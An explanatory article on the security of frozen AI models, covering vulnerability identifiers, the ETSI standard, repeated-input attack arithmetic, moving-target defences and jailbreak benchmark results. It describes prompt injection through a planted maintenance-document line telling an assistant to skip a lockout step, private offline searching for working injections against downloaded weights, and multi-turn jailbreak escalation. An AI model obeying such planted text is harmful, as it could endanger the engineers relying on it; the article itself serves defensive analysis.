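# Security and containment of AI models that are no longer updated

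## What a frozen model is and how it differs from an unchanged program

A frozen model is an AI model whose weights no longer change, whether it is still in use or only stored. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. A large language model, the kind behind chat assistants, has billions of them. Training ends after weeks or months, but a model can stay in use for years. Companies build products on one version of a model and keep using it, others download a model and run it on their own machines, manufacturers put models into cameras and cars, and developers store old models after they stop selling access to them.

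The security of frozen models is a fairly new concern, but organisations have always run software that nobody updates. Their security teams routinely keep track of what they run, read the supplier's bulletins, install patches, and isolate or replace the software when the patches stop. Only part of this routine carries over to a frozen model, because weights are a different sort of object from a program. Meanwhile, people keep finding new ways to attack old models and to get more out of them.

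### The weights and the software around them

In 2024, a hypothetical utility company downloaded an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download and run. The model has 70 billion parameters (here, another word for weights), stored at two bytes each in a file of about 140 gigabytes. The company has run the same file on its own servers ever since to answer its engineers' questions about maintenance documents, such as how often to inspect a type of transformer, which valve to close first, or what the latest revision of a procedure changed.

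The file does nothing without serving software, the programs that load the weights, accept requests, do the arithmetic and return answers. A language model writes text in small pieces. At each step, the software uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next piece. It then picks one, a choice that people tend to credit to the model. Whoever configures the software decides whether it always picks the most likely piece or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

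The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The utility's harness only searches the document store, puts the passages it finds next to the engineer's question, and sends both to the model. A more elaborate harness would let the model run its own searches, try again after a poor result, or open a work order. The same weights could then do much more, whether useful or harmful. Guardrails are filters or rules outside the weights that check what enters or leaves a model. For example, a guardrail might withhold any answer that gives a switching sequence without naming the document it came from.

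A model's name does not always refer to a frozen model. A snapshot is frozen because it is one fixed, named version of a model's weights. Commercial providers also offer aliases, which are names that the provider can point to a different snapshot. A customer who calls an alias may therefore get new weights without changing anything.

"The model hasn't changed" means only that its weights are the same. If the utility upgraded its serving software, added ten thousand documents and loosened a filter in the same week, the assistant would behave differently even though every byte of the weights file was unchanged.

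### Who can change what

Many businesses pin a version of a provider's model by naming a specific snapshot in every request they send over the internet. The provider holds the weights and could alter them, but offering a snapshot amounts to a promise not to. The provider also runs the serving software and its own filters, and it can patch or tighten these at any time without renaming the snapshot. The customer controls the prompts, the harness, any filters of its own, and the choice of snapshot. The provider decides when to withdraw the model. It first announces a deprecation, which is notice of the withdrawal, and later retires the model, which then stops answering requests.

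The utility, by contrast, hosts open weights itself, so only the utility can change the system, including the weights. The model's developer cannot repair or recall the utility's copy. If the developer publishes an improved version, the old file stays unchanged until the utility decides otherwise. The model is "frozen" only because the utility has a policy of not changing it, and the utility could drop that policy at any time.

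The manufacturer has most of the control over a model inside a device, because it can ship new weights in a firmware update if the device has a connection and the product is still supported. The owner can usually do little more than restrict the device's network access or unplug it.

Weights may also be kept in storage, as when a developer keeps a copy of a retired model. They receive no inputs, so no one can manipulate them through prompts. Their custodian decides who may read the file, and the danger is that someone copies it or loads it again. Whoever loads it supplies their own harness and guardrails, or no guardrails, and the filters that protected the model in service may no longer exist.

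### Why leave the weights alone?

The most obvious reason to keep a model's weights frozen is that someone has checked them. The utility's engineers compared the assistant's answers with the manuals before they let anyone rely on it, and their results hold only for the weights they tested. A model with new weights might give better answers on average but get one valve wrong that the old model got right, and nobody would know in advance which valve. A scientist who wants to repeat an experiment, or an auditor who wants to see how the model produced an answer, also needs the original weights.

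Formal approval and cost also discourage updates. A certificate typically covers a particular version, so a change can reopen the approval process. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European telecommunications standards body, recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and put it through new security testing and evaluation. This is sensible advice, but it adds the cost of another round of tests to every major update. The standard also recommends that developers offer operators previews and versioned interfaces so that they can evaluate a change before it reaches them, which endorses pinning, at least as a temporary measure.

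Some sites also cannot practically update often. A ship, or a substation behind an air gap (no connection to outside networks), gets new weights when a person carries them in.

These are generally good reasons for freezing a model. Models also stay frozen through inertia, probably more often than anyone would record in a risk register.

### A frozen model beside an unchanged binary

A security team would naturally start by comparing a frozen model with a binary, which is a program in the form a machine runs.

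| Point of comparison | Unchanged binary | Frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A hash identifies the exact copy | A hash identifies the exact copy |
| Copying and running | Runs unchanged while suitable machines exist | Runs unchanged while suitable machines and serving software exist |
| Where a flaw sits | Usually in particular lines of code | In a tendency that spreads over the weights |
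| Repair | The supplier's patch replaces those lines | More training, which can alter other behaviour |
| What an attacker sends | Usually malformed or specially built data | Often ordinary sentences |
| Repeatability | The same input in the same state usually gives the same output | Answers may vary between runs |
| News of flaws | Supplier bulletins and public records list them by version | No comparable list exists for snapshots |
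| Finding out whether a copy has a flaw | A scanner compares version numbers with the list | The operator has to test the model |

A frozen model shares some useful properties with an unchanged program. For example, a hash works on 140 gigabytes of weights just as it does on a payroll program. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if even one byte of the file changes. The first problematic difference between the two is where a flaw is located.

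In July 2001 the Code Red worm got into Microsoft's web servers through an error in a single line of code (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial Machine Learning*). Someone could find that line, correct it and send the correction to every customer. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a model has no such line because it is shaped by data rather than by a programmer's logic.

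Suppose a contractor discovers that the utility's model will explain how to defeat a safety interlock if the question is set in a story about a stranded repair crew. That tendency is spread across many weights that also help answer harmless questions. More training can reduce it but can also change other answers unintentionally, and the company then has a new model but test results only for the old one. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how anyone would confirm that a "patched" model performs as well as its predecessor and no longer has the same vulnerability, given that attacks built against one model often work on another.

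Security practice distinguishes fixes from mitigations. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) defines a fix as either a patch that removes the vulnerable code or the retirement of the vulnerable system. A mitigation, such as dividing up the network or filtering inputs and traffic, reduces the impact but leaves the vulnerable code in place. By definition, a frozen model's weights cannot be patched, so the only possible fix is retirement, though mitigations remain available for as long as the model runs.

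Attacks also take a different form. Breaking a program usually takes an input that violates the programmer's assumptions, such as a field that is too long or a malformed packet. A language model receives its instructions and its reading material as one stream of text, so a plain sentence can be enough. For example, an attacker could add a line to a maintenance document that tells the assistant to leave out the lockout step. A document viewer would only display the line, but the model may follow it. This is called prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if they came from its user. When the user writes an input to make the model produce what it was trained to refuse, that input is usually called a jailbreak.

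A frozen model can also answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Some of this variation comes from random sampling in the serving software. Even with sampling switched off, small rounding differences between machines, or between a busy server and an idle one, can change which of two closely matched words the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that word. If a bad answer has a 1 in 200 chance of appearing on each run, a test of 50 independent runs will therefore miss it about 78 percent of the time. The operator controls part of this variation. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, a category in a public list of weakness types, includes an entry for insecure settings of the parameters that govern a generative model's output. An administrator can correct such settings in a configuration file without changing the weights.

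The last difference is how an operator learns about a flaw. Spring and colleagues describe how this normally works for software. A scanner finds that a web server runs Apache version 2.2.31, looks up the version, and reports that it has the flaw CVE-2017-9788 and needs an upgrade. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue that gives each known software flaw an identifier. The utility's scanner can check its servers this way every night, but it has nothing to look up for the weights, so its report will omit any flaws that researchers have published about that snapshot.

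### Old programs have some of the same troubles

Like a frozen model, an unchanged program becomes riskier with age. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy. It lists environmental changes as a cause, alongside defects in the code. By that definition, a program can become vulnerable even if its code never changes. Old code may also soon get more attention. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Daniel Larson of the US cybersecurity agency CISA described AI tools finding flaws in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should assign the identifier. This is one panellist's account, without counts, but it fits the meeting's general theme that reports are accumulating faster than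 people can handle them.

Some flaws in ordinary software also can't be traced to a particular line of code. MD5 is an algorithm for computing hashes, and by 2008 attackers could in practice construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. Programs that followed the MD5 specification perfectly still had this problem, so the remedy was to stop using MD5. Spring and colleagues place flaws in learning algorithms at this same level of abstraction, and a broken cryptographic algorithm is probably the closest equivalent to a flawed model in traditional security. The comparison is useful for a sceptical IT department, because such departments have already migrated away from things that worked exactly as specified.

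Much of what surrounds a frozen model is ordinary software with ordinary bugs. TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, has had buffer overflows with CVE identifiers. Some file formats for weights can carry code that runs when the serving software opens the file. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* attributes this risk to the format and the loading software, because converting the file to a safe format or switching to another framework removes it. The utility can do either without changing the weights. MITRE likewise notes that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities describe weaknesses that appear in most kinds of software.

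That last observation calls for some caution, because vulnerability reporting systems grew up around software, so a tally of public reports would show mostly software flaws in any case. Still, it is encouraging for the utility, which can handle a fair share of the assistant's attack surface through its normal patching schedule. A new version of the serving software can change small numerical details and occasionally an answer, so someone should check the assistant's answers after a patch.

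Some unchanged programs also have no one maintaining them. Utility engineers will know several controller programs from the 1990s that get no security bulletins or patches because their makers have gone out of business. A frozen model differs from these programs mainly in that no one can cleanly replace part of its weights, and that attackers can use plain language against it.

### Patching and identifiers, 2020 to 2026

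The idea that models should have something like a patch cycle predates today's chat assistants. For a 2020 paper, Siva Kumar and colleagues, all at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, which matches if the three government bodies that gave no satisfactory answer are added.) Only six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

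The paper's short passage on patching is the researchers' own account of a gap between ordinary software and models, not a tally of interview answers. Ordinary software had Patch Tuesday, the monthly day on which Microsoft and others release their fixes. For models, the only precedent the researchers could cite was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft suspended after users corrupted its behaviour. They doubted that every system could be suspended, especially models on devices in the field, and they knew of no guidelines for patching a vulnerable model. The sample left out startups, leaned heavily towards security-sensitive fields and came mostly from the United States and Europe, so it is weak evidence of how organisations in general stood even then. One organisation that bought machine learning as a service told the interviewers it expected the provider to supply robust algorithms, but a company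 that downloads its weights has no such provider to rely on.

In the same year Spring and colleagues, who worked at the institute that houses CERT/CC, ran a thought experiment in which flaws in machine learning got CVE identifiers. CERT/CC had already published a notice that models trained by gradient descent, the standard training method, are vulnerable to inputs that force a wrong classification. The researchers checked that notice against each clause of the CVE rules and found that, read literally, the rules entitled it to an identifier. They also tried to score its severity and got 10 out of 10, which they took as a sign that the scoring system did not suit the case.

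Several of the centre's analysts were unpersuaded. They objected that nobody owns gradient descent, so nobody is responsible for fixing it, and that not every trained model faces input from attackers. They also noted that many organisations have a policy of promptly fixing every flaw that has an identifier, while the only known remedy here was layers of defence around the model. They would have preferred to list the problem as a general type of weakness. The paper then turns to giving identifiers to individual trained models, and its reasons apply very well to a frozen snapshot: a trained model has a defined version, can persist for a long time, and can become vulnerable through contact with its environment.

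Hardly any such entries followed. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) identifies only one as of September 2022, for an attack that copied a model's behaviour to get past the spam filter in an email security product. It also reports a concern from a workshop on the subject: the usual process keeps a flaw secret until a patch is ready, and it is unclear how that would work when a patch may never come.

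The CVE programme has worked on the question since then and does not appear to have settled it. Early in 2025 its AI Working Group surveyed members about which cases deserve an identifier, and the January notes of the CVE Board (2025) describe the results as "surprisingly mixed". The group published a blog post on assigning identifiers on 18 February (CVE Program, 2025). By October it had drafted a playbook on when flaws in AI products should receive identifiers, which covered topics including prompt injection and unsafe model loading. According to the CVE Board (2025) minutes for that month, the group emphasised that most issues arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves. In April 2026 MITRE, which leads the CVE programme, still had difficulty distinguishing common AI attacks from the weaknesses that make them possible.

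Without a firm rule, practice depends on the organisations that assign the identifiers. The CVE rules that Spring and colleagues worked from give these organisations wide discretion over what counts as a vulnerability. OpenAI (2025), which assigns identifiers for its own products, excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses from its CVE policy and directs such reports to other channels. It generally assigns identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, but usually not to flaws on its own servers. A customer with a pinned version at OpenAI should therefore expect no CVE record for the model's behaviour and usually none for the software that serves it.

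Applications do get vulnerability records. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, includes one example, CVE-2024-3303, in its *Common Weakness Enumeration*. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue from GitLab, a platform for software developers. The record doesn't need to name a model, because it lists which GitLab versions have the flaw and which don't, and an administrator can act on that the same day.

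NVIDIA argues that this is how things should be. It proposes testing any CVE aimed at a model by asking whether the model has failed in its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the issue is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users find and remedy it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no, because the model did what its parameters made it do and the application around it failed to control who could send what. Similarly, if an attacker enters commands into a web form and the database executes them, the fault lies with the application that passed them on. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for weights in which someone has deliberately planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

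The argument depends largely on the comparison with databases, which is its weak point. Databases give programmers a dependable way to keep commands apart from data, but no equally dependable method is in general use for language models. Under the rules that Spring and colleagues examined, a protocol or other shared specification gets its own identifier if there is no secure way to use it. If there is a secure way, each product that uses the specification insecurely gets its own identifier instead. By the same reasoning, someone who doubts that any application can fully contain a model has a reason to want the identifier on the model.

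NVIDIA's second test also looks different for a frozen snapshot. When a provider keeps changing its models, a record of a flaw may soon be out of date. A jailbreak tuned to one fixed set of weights stays reproducible for as long as anyone runs them, so the utility would want to know about it. But the CERT/CC analysts had a point that an identifier would not provide a fix. The utility would learn of the problem and still have to mitigate it or retire the model.

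Some researchers have stopped trying to extend the software scheme and want a parallel one. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) reserves "vulnerability" for a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. It uses "flaw" for any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design, and proposes a separate disclosure process for flaws. The interlock case described earlier would count as a flaw under this definition, without any need to settle whose software was at fault.

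The closest thing to such a process in operation is FLARE-AI, a reporting system built with CERT/CC and several AI developers. To design it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that a useful report needs the model's version and the channel through which the reporter reached it, yet most systems collect only the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text field. If a report names only a model family, the utility can't tell whether its 2024 snapshot has the flaw. Recipients also don't share reports by default, so someone who finds an attack that works on many models has to notify each affected party separately.

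FLARE-AI eases that burden by producing one standard report that the reporter can send to several places. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* lists the possible recipients as independent third parties, government agencies, incident databases, model-hosting platforms and developers. The list doesn't include companies that only run a downloaded model, so they would have to look for the reports themselves.

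### A European standard for the missing patch

The ETSI standard helps to make somebody responsible. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw anything that conflicts with it. Like other European standards, it is voluntary until a law or contract refers to it. In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

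Two of the five groups of people and organisations it defines have most of the duties. A Developer creates or adapts an AI model or system. A System Operator embeds or deploys one in its own infrastructure, or is responsible for maintaining it. The same organisation can be both. The utility is clearly a System Operator, and it is arguably also the Developer of its assistant, because it built the assistant by putting a search harness around someone else's model.

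Provision 5.4.1-1 requires Developers to supply security updates and patches "where possible". Provision 5.4.1-1.1 requires them to have mechanisms and contingency plans to mitigate security risks, particularly where they cannot provide updates. This is an unusually direct acknowledgement that some AI systems will go without patches, but the provision does not specify what a plan should contain or how long the duty lasts. The standard's definition of guardrails has a similar gap. It covers any predefined constraint on a system's outputs and behaviours, regardless of where the constraint sits, although only constraints outside the model can still be adjusted once its weights are frozen.

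Provision 5.1.3-2 requires Developers who cannot resolve a security threat to tell System Operators, so that the operators can work out what the threat means for their own systems. Operators must then tell End-users. The notice should describe the risk and its potential impact, and recommend ways to address or monitor it. In principle, such notices would serve as the supplier bulletins that frozen models otherwise lack.

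How well it works depends on whether the developer knows who uses the model. A provider with pinned versions can write to everyone on its customer list. A developer who released open weights in 2024 may not know that the utility exists, so the utility will probably get no notice from the developer. The standard acknowledges that some Developer provisions are less applicable to systems that involve open-source models.

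If the company counts as the Developer of its own assistant, though, the duty under 5.4.1-1.1 falls on the company, which must write the contingency plan and inform the End-users, who are its own engineers. In a short notice, the company could usefully tell them that a document from an outside contractor can contain text that changes what the assistant tells them, that the company has no way to remove this weakness from the model, and that they should read the procedure in the original document before operating a switch.

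## Estimating how risk grows while the weights stay the same

The utility would have to revise that notice from time to time, because the weakness can become more serious while the weights stay the same. Attackers have more time to search for an input that works, and people build better harnesses that get more out of an old model. An operator can roughly estimate both effects, but the estimates depend heavily on assumptions.

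### One mistake, repeated

Ian Goodfellow, then at Google Brain, set out the simplest version of the argument in *A Research Agenda* (2019). He offered no experiments, but reasoned about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. Developers train a classifier, test it, freeze it, and then use it indefinitely. Freezing it makes sense because further training can ruin a model that worked.

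A test before deployment normally assumes that later inputs will come from the same source as the test inputs and arrive independently of each other. Even without an attacker, the inputs can change. If the utility replaces its transformers, its engineers will ask different questions, and a model that answered the old ones well may do worse. This is drift, a change in the inputs or the world that makes a fixed model less accurate or less safe. Drift also affects filters that detect attacks. An attacker can break the assumption of independence by finding one input that makes the model fail and sending it repeatedly. Goodfellow complained that most research on defences dealt with altered inputs and ignored repeated ones.

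Suppose a classifier is wrong on a share r of ordinary inputs, and an attacker can send m inputs in total. The attacker sends ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong, which takes 1/r attempts on average, and then repeats that one. All of the remaining m − 1/r inputs fail, so:

error rate under attack = (m − 1/r) / m

Goodfellow's example was a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 10,000 test images. With r = 0.02, the model is right 98 percent of the time in testing. The attacker needs 50 attempts on average to find a mistake, and the model then gets the other 9,950 inputs wrong, which raises its error rate to 99.5 percent. (He reports 99.51 percent, which matches if the mistake on the fiftieth input is also counted.)

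A more accurate model helps less than one might expect. To hold the error rate under attack to 5 percent over 10,000 inputs, r would have to fall to about 0.0001, roughly 200 times lower than before. Goodfellow thought this was out of reach for many tasks, because even the best possible classifier would probably get more than 1 in 10,000 inputs wrong. Even at that r, the same formula gives an error rate of about 50 percent over 20,000 inputs and about 90 percent over 100,000. For any r above zero, the rate approaches 100 percent as m grows, and m keeps growing while a frozen model stays in service.

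When mistakes are rare, the formula underestimates how often the classifier will be wrong, because it uses the average search length and some searches end early. A classifier with r = 0.0001 would be wrong about 37 percent of the time over 10,000 inputs, averaged over lucky and unlucky attackers. Keeping that average to 5 percent would require an r of about 0.00001.

Randomness makes each mistake less reliable for an attacker, but the attacker can still try each input several times, estimate how often it fails, and decide whether to keep using it or look for a better one. If the correct category is not the model's most likely output for some input, that input will fail at least half the time for as long as the probabilities stay fixed. Letting the model decline to answer has a similar limit, because the search still works if any mistakes remain. If the utility increased the randomness in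 its serving software, it would mostly change how many times an attacker has to try.

The search is more practical when failed attempts have few consequences for the attacker. Goodfellow compared a face recognition system at a guarded door with a detector for fake images. Someone who keeps turning up at the door in different patterned glasses will probably get arrested, while someone who uploads fake images from anonymous accounts can watch which ones get through and lose nothing when the others are blocked. He also noted that if the face recognition system is on sale, the attacker can buy a copy, find a weakness at home, and visit the door once. An attacker can do the same with open weights, which are free to download.

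### The same argument for a language model

The argument needs some adjustment for language models, because an attacker usually wants a specific bad answer, and Goodfellow's attack is weaker in that case. As a rough guide, he divided r by the number of possible outputs. The attack is still workable with ten categories of photograph, but it is much less likely to succeed against speech recognition, where the output is a whole sentence. By the same logic, an attacker who sent the utility's assistant ordinary questions about transformers could wait a very long time for the one wrong answer they wanted. Attackers therefore write inputs designed to cause the failure, and the risk depends on how often those inputs work.

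Suppose each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success. A contractor who wants to plant a harmful line in a maintenance document could download the same model, build a rough imitation of the assistant, and try 5,000 lines in private. The chance that every line fails is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7 percent, so the chance that at least one works is about 99.3 percent. The utility sees none of these attempts and receives one ordinary-looking document.

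| Chance per attempt | 50 attempts | 500 attempts | 5,000 attempts | 50,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.5% | 99.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.3% | 99.3% |

A model that is ten times harder to attack therefore takes ten times as many attempts to break, which may not be much when a computer writes them. The contractor also doesn't have to make all the attempts. Everyone who experiments with a popular open-weight model adds to the total, and some of them publish what they find.

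These figures assume that the attempts are independent, that a line found on the private copy also works on the utility's system, and that nobody detects the search. Independence is the weakest assumption, because a model that resists one wording of a trick will probably resist many similar wordings. 5,000 attempts may therefore be equivalent to far fewer independent ones. But an attacker who learns from each failure could have a better chance of success than the table shows.

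Extra attempts seem to help some attacks much more than others. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports success rates against Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, for a single query and for the full number of queries allowed. One attack's success rate rose from 11.93 percent to 44.00 percent with the extra queries, while another's rose only from 1.67 percent to 2.00 percent.

A planted line that works on the private copy might also fail on the real system, because the contractor doesn't know the utility's exact prompt or which other passages will appear beside the line. They can allow for this by choosing a line that works under many different prompts. The frozen weights then help the contractor, because the model won't change before the document arrives. If a customer called the model through an alias instead, the weights might be updated in the meantime and the line might stop working.

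Detection matters most for models behind a provider's interface, where every attempt passes through the provider's servers. If the provider suspended an account after 50 failed attempts, an attacker with a 0.1 percent chance of success per attempt would have less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding before the suspension. This protection doesn't apply if someone steals the weights or if anyone can download the model.

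### A model that keeps changing

Goodfellow concluded that any fixed model would be a "sitting duck" and that a secure model would have to change continually while in use. He illustrated this with a deliberately crude defence, a classifier that remembers every input and refuses to classify any it has seen before. An attacker can then exploit each mistake only once, so the error rate under attack falls back to r or lower.

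Goodfellow did not recommend using this defense. An attacker could get around it by adding a little noise to each repeated input. A spam filter that worked this way would also refuse to judge a legitimate email sent to two people. Someone with a copy of the model could collect thousands of different mistakes in advance and use each one once, which would bring the error rate back to 100 percent. Goodfellow hoped that a better design would change unpredictably enough that a stolen copy would no longer match it. He expected a changing model to need other protections too, such as limits on the number of queries, and thought it might show no benefit until those were in place.

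Other researchers have built more serious versions, called moving-target defences. *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) describes one for devices such as cars. Manufacturers often put the same model in every unit, so an attacker who extracts it from one can prepare inputs that fool them all. In this design, each car uses its computer's idle time to make several altered copies of the factory model and retrain them. The copies vote on what the camera sees, and strong disagreement among them is a sign of an attack.

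Inputs built to fool the original model still fooled a new one 7 to 17 percent of the time, which is partly why the researchers used several new models and had them vote. The compute required is proportional to the number of models, although stopping the vote early once the answer was clear reduced the time by a factor of up to five.

*Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) describes a system that answers queries from a pool of models and replaces the whole pool after a set number of queries. To make each pool, the system creates variants of one accurate model by slightly changing its weights. These changes tend to make the variants less accurate, so the system retrains each one on differently transformed data, and it trains some of them on examples of attacks. A detector sends suspicious inputs to the attack-trained variants and ordinary inputs to the rest, and the system returns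 the most confident model's answer. The paper reports that this was more robust than training a single fixed model on attack examples, and that it preserved accuracy on ordinary inputs.

The experiments tested the defence on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, against four kinds of attack, using models far smaller than a 70-billion-parameter language model. A pool of ten models of that size would take up about 1.4 terabytes, and the operator would have to retrain ten more before the first pool ran out. The utility's engineers would also have to recheck the answers about valves for every pool, and avoiding those checks was a large part of why they froze the model. In practice, an operator that wants to keep its tested weights has to put any changing part of the defence outside them.

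### Do older models do worse under attack?

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that older models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks, though this evidence is easy to misread. It tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models, four from Meta's Llama series and eight from OpenAI's GPT series. Applying each method to 60 harmful questions, ten in each of six categories, produced 660 attack prompts. An attack counted as a success only if the model understood the harmful request and answered it completely. Newer models had lower attack success rates overall, and the trend was particularly clear within a single family.

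This result compares different sets of weights at one time, so it doesn't show how quickly a frozen model becomes less secure. An older model in the study might have been just as weak at release. To measure ageing, researchers would need to keep one set of weights and attack it every year with the best methods then available. Doing this for the utility's snapshot would produce a series of dated results, and any lasting increase in successful attacks would come from better methods.

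The comparison may also be skewed because the researchers used Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-4o-mini to help write the attack prompts, which may have suited some targets better than others. Commercial models may also have protections outside their weights. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), a benchmark of jailbreak attacks and defences, found higher success rates on models that researchers could run themselves than on models behind a provider's interface. It attributes this to some attacks triggering the providers' content filters. So a hosted model's low score may not be due entirely to better weights, and the utility might not get the same score by downloading a newer model and running it without filters.

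For the utility, the trend mostly indicates how much security it gives up by keeping its 2024 model. If newer models resist today's attacks better, that loss grows even if nobody finds a new attack on the old one.

A Cisco study, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), tested eight open-weight models that are more like the utility's. The researchers sent each model 1,024 single prompts with no follow-up. They also ran conversations averaging 5 to 10 turns, in which an attacking model adapted to each reply. The attacker might start with harmless questions and gradually escalate, or split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces.

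| Model | Success rate, single prompt | Success rate, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Meta Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| Zhipu AI GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| OpenAI GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Google Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.33% | 25.86% |

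On average, single prompts succeeded 13.11 percent of the time and conversations 64.21 percent. For Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters like the utility's model, the rates were 16.70 percent and 87.02 percent. A company that had tested it only with single prompts would have recorded about one success in six and greatly underestimated the risk from an attacker who used a conversation.

These results deserve some scepticism. Cisco used its own commercial testing product, and the report recommends the kind of protection that Cisco sells. The prompts came from a proprietary database, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and fairly weak model, both ran the conversations and judged whether they had succeeded. Different judges can score the same answers very differently. The report also gives a total of 499 conversations across all the models, or only about 62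 per model if divided evenly. The very large gaps are therefore more trustworthy than the ranking of models with similar scores.

### More capability from the same weights

The harm an attacker can do also depends on the model's capabilities, which can increase after training ends. Elicitation means getting more capability out of fixed weights through better prompts, better tools or more computing time. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to estimate how much such techniques improve capabilities. They used published results for fourteen examples and ran no experiments of their own.

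Those results came from many different tests, so the researchers converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement without the technique. For example, the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 did better on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, when its prompt included solved examples than the 175-billion-parameter version did without any. The larger version took about 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 26.

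Many of the techniques involved some extra training and therefore produced new weights. These did not:

| Technique | What it adds | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, about 2 on two other tests | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Chain of thought | Reasoning written out step by step | Over 9 on many tests | About 10 times as much |
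| Tree of thoughts | A search through alternative lines of reasoning | Too little data | About 100 times as much |
| LATS, an agent harness | Repeated attempts, with feedback on failures | Over 10 on a programming test | About 80 times as much |

Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate. Most of the estimates are lower bounds, and a gain on one kind of task doesn't make a model better at everything. When they checked chain of thought on some newer models, the gains were smaller. Cost is less of an obstacle than it looks, because someone who needs only one answer can afford to pay even 100 times the price of a cheap one.

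For techniques that involve extra training, the one-time cost was typically below 1 percent of the cost of the original training. The low cost matters for misuse of open weights, since anyone can train their own copy, but it doesn't affect the copy on the utility's servers.

That study is now three years old, and harnesses have improved a great deal since. In September 2026, ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, its set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the other, called the Provider Adapter.

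The standard harness and the Provider Adapter differed mainly in what they let the model remember. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The adapter also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps and condensed long conversations. The two best scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap appears at every setting. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapter, and at "low" it scored 17.5 percent and 98.0 percent. The adapter runs also cost less.

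TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against a widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and the 7.8 percent scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol got its score with the standard harness, so the difference in harnesses explains much of the gap.

Sol also provides a better example of a score that rose later. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes Sol's low official result to the harness. It discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time, and it dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 percent to 38.3 percent. OpenAI had an interest in a better score, but ARC Prize's later results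 for Astra make the explanation more believable.

Strands Agents, which publishes an open-source harness, claims a larger jump for Anthropic's Opus 5, from 30.16 percent to 99.95 percent. Strands Agents was testing its own product, so this result is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's figures.

These results don't show that the utility's 2024 model has hidden abilities on the same scale. OpenAI trains its recent models to keep their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards it handicaps them badly. An older model without that training would probably gain less from a harness that keeps its reasoning. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, and a high score on them isn't evidence that a model can do anything dangerous.

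### What a release test leaves open

A safety test at release covers a particular combination of weights, harness and attacks. Only the weights will stay the same, and they are usually what people mean when they say a model passed.

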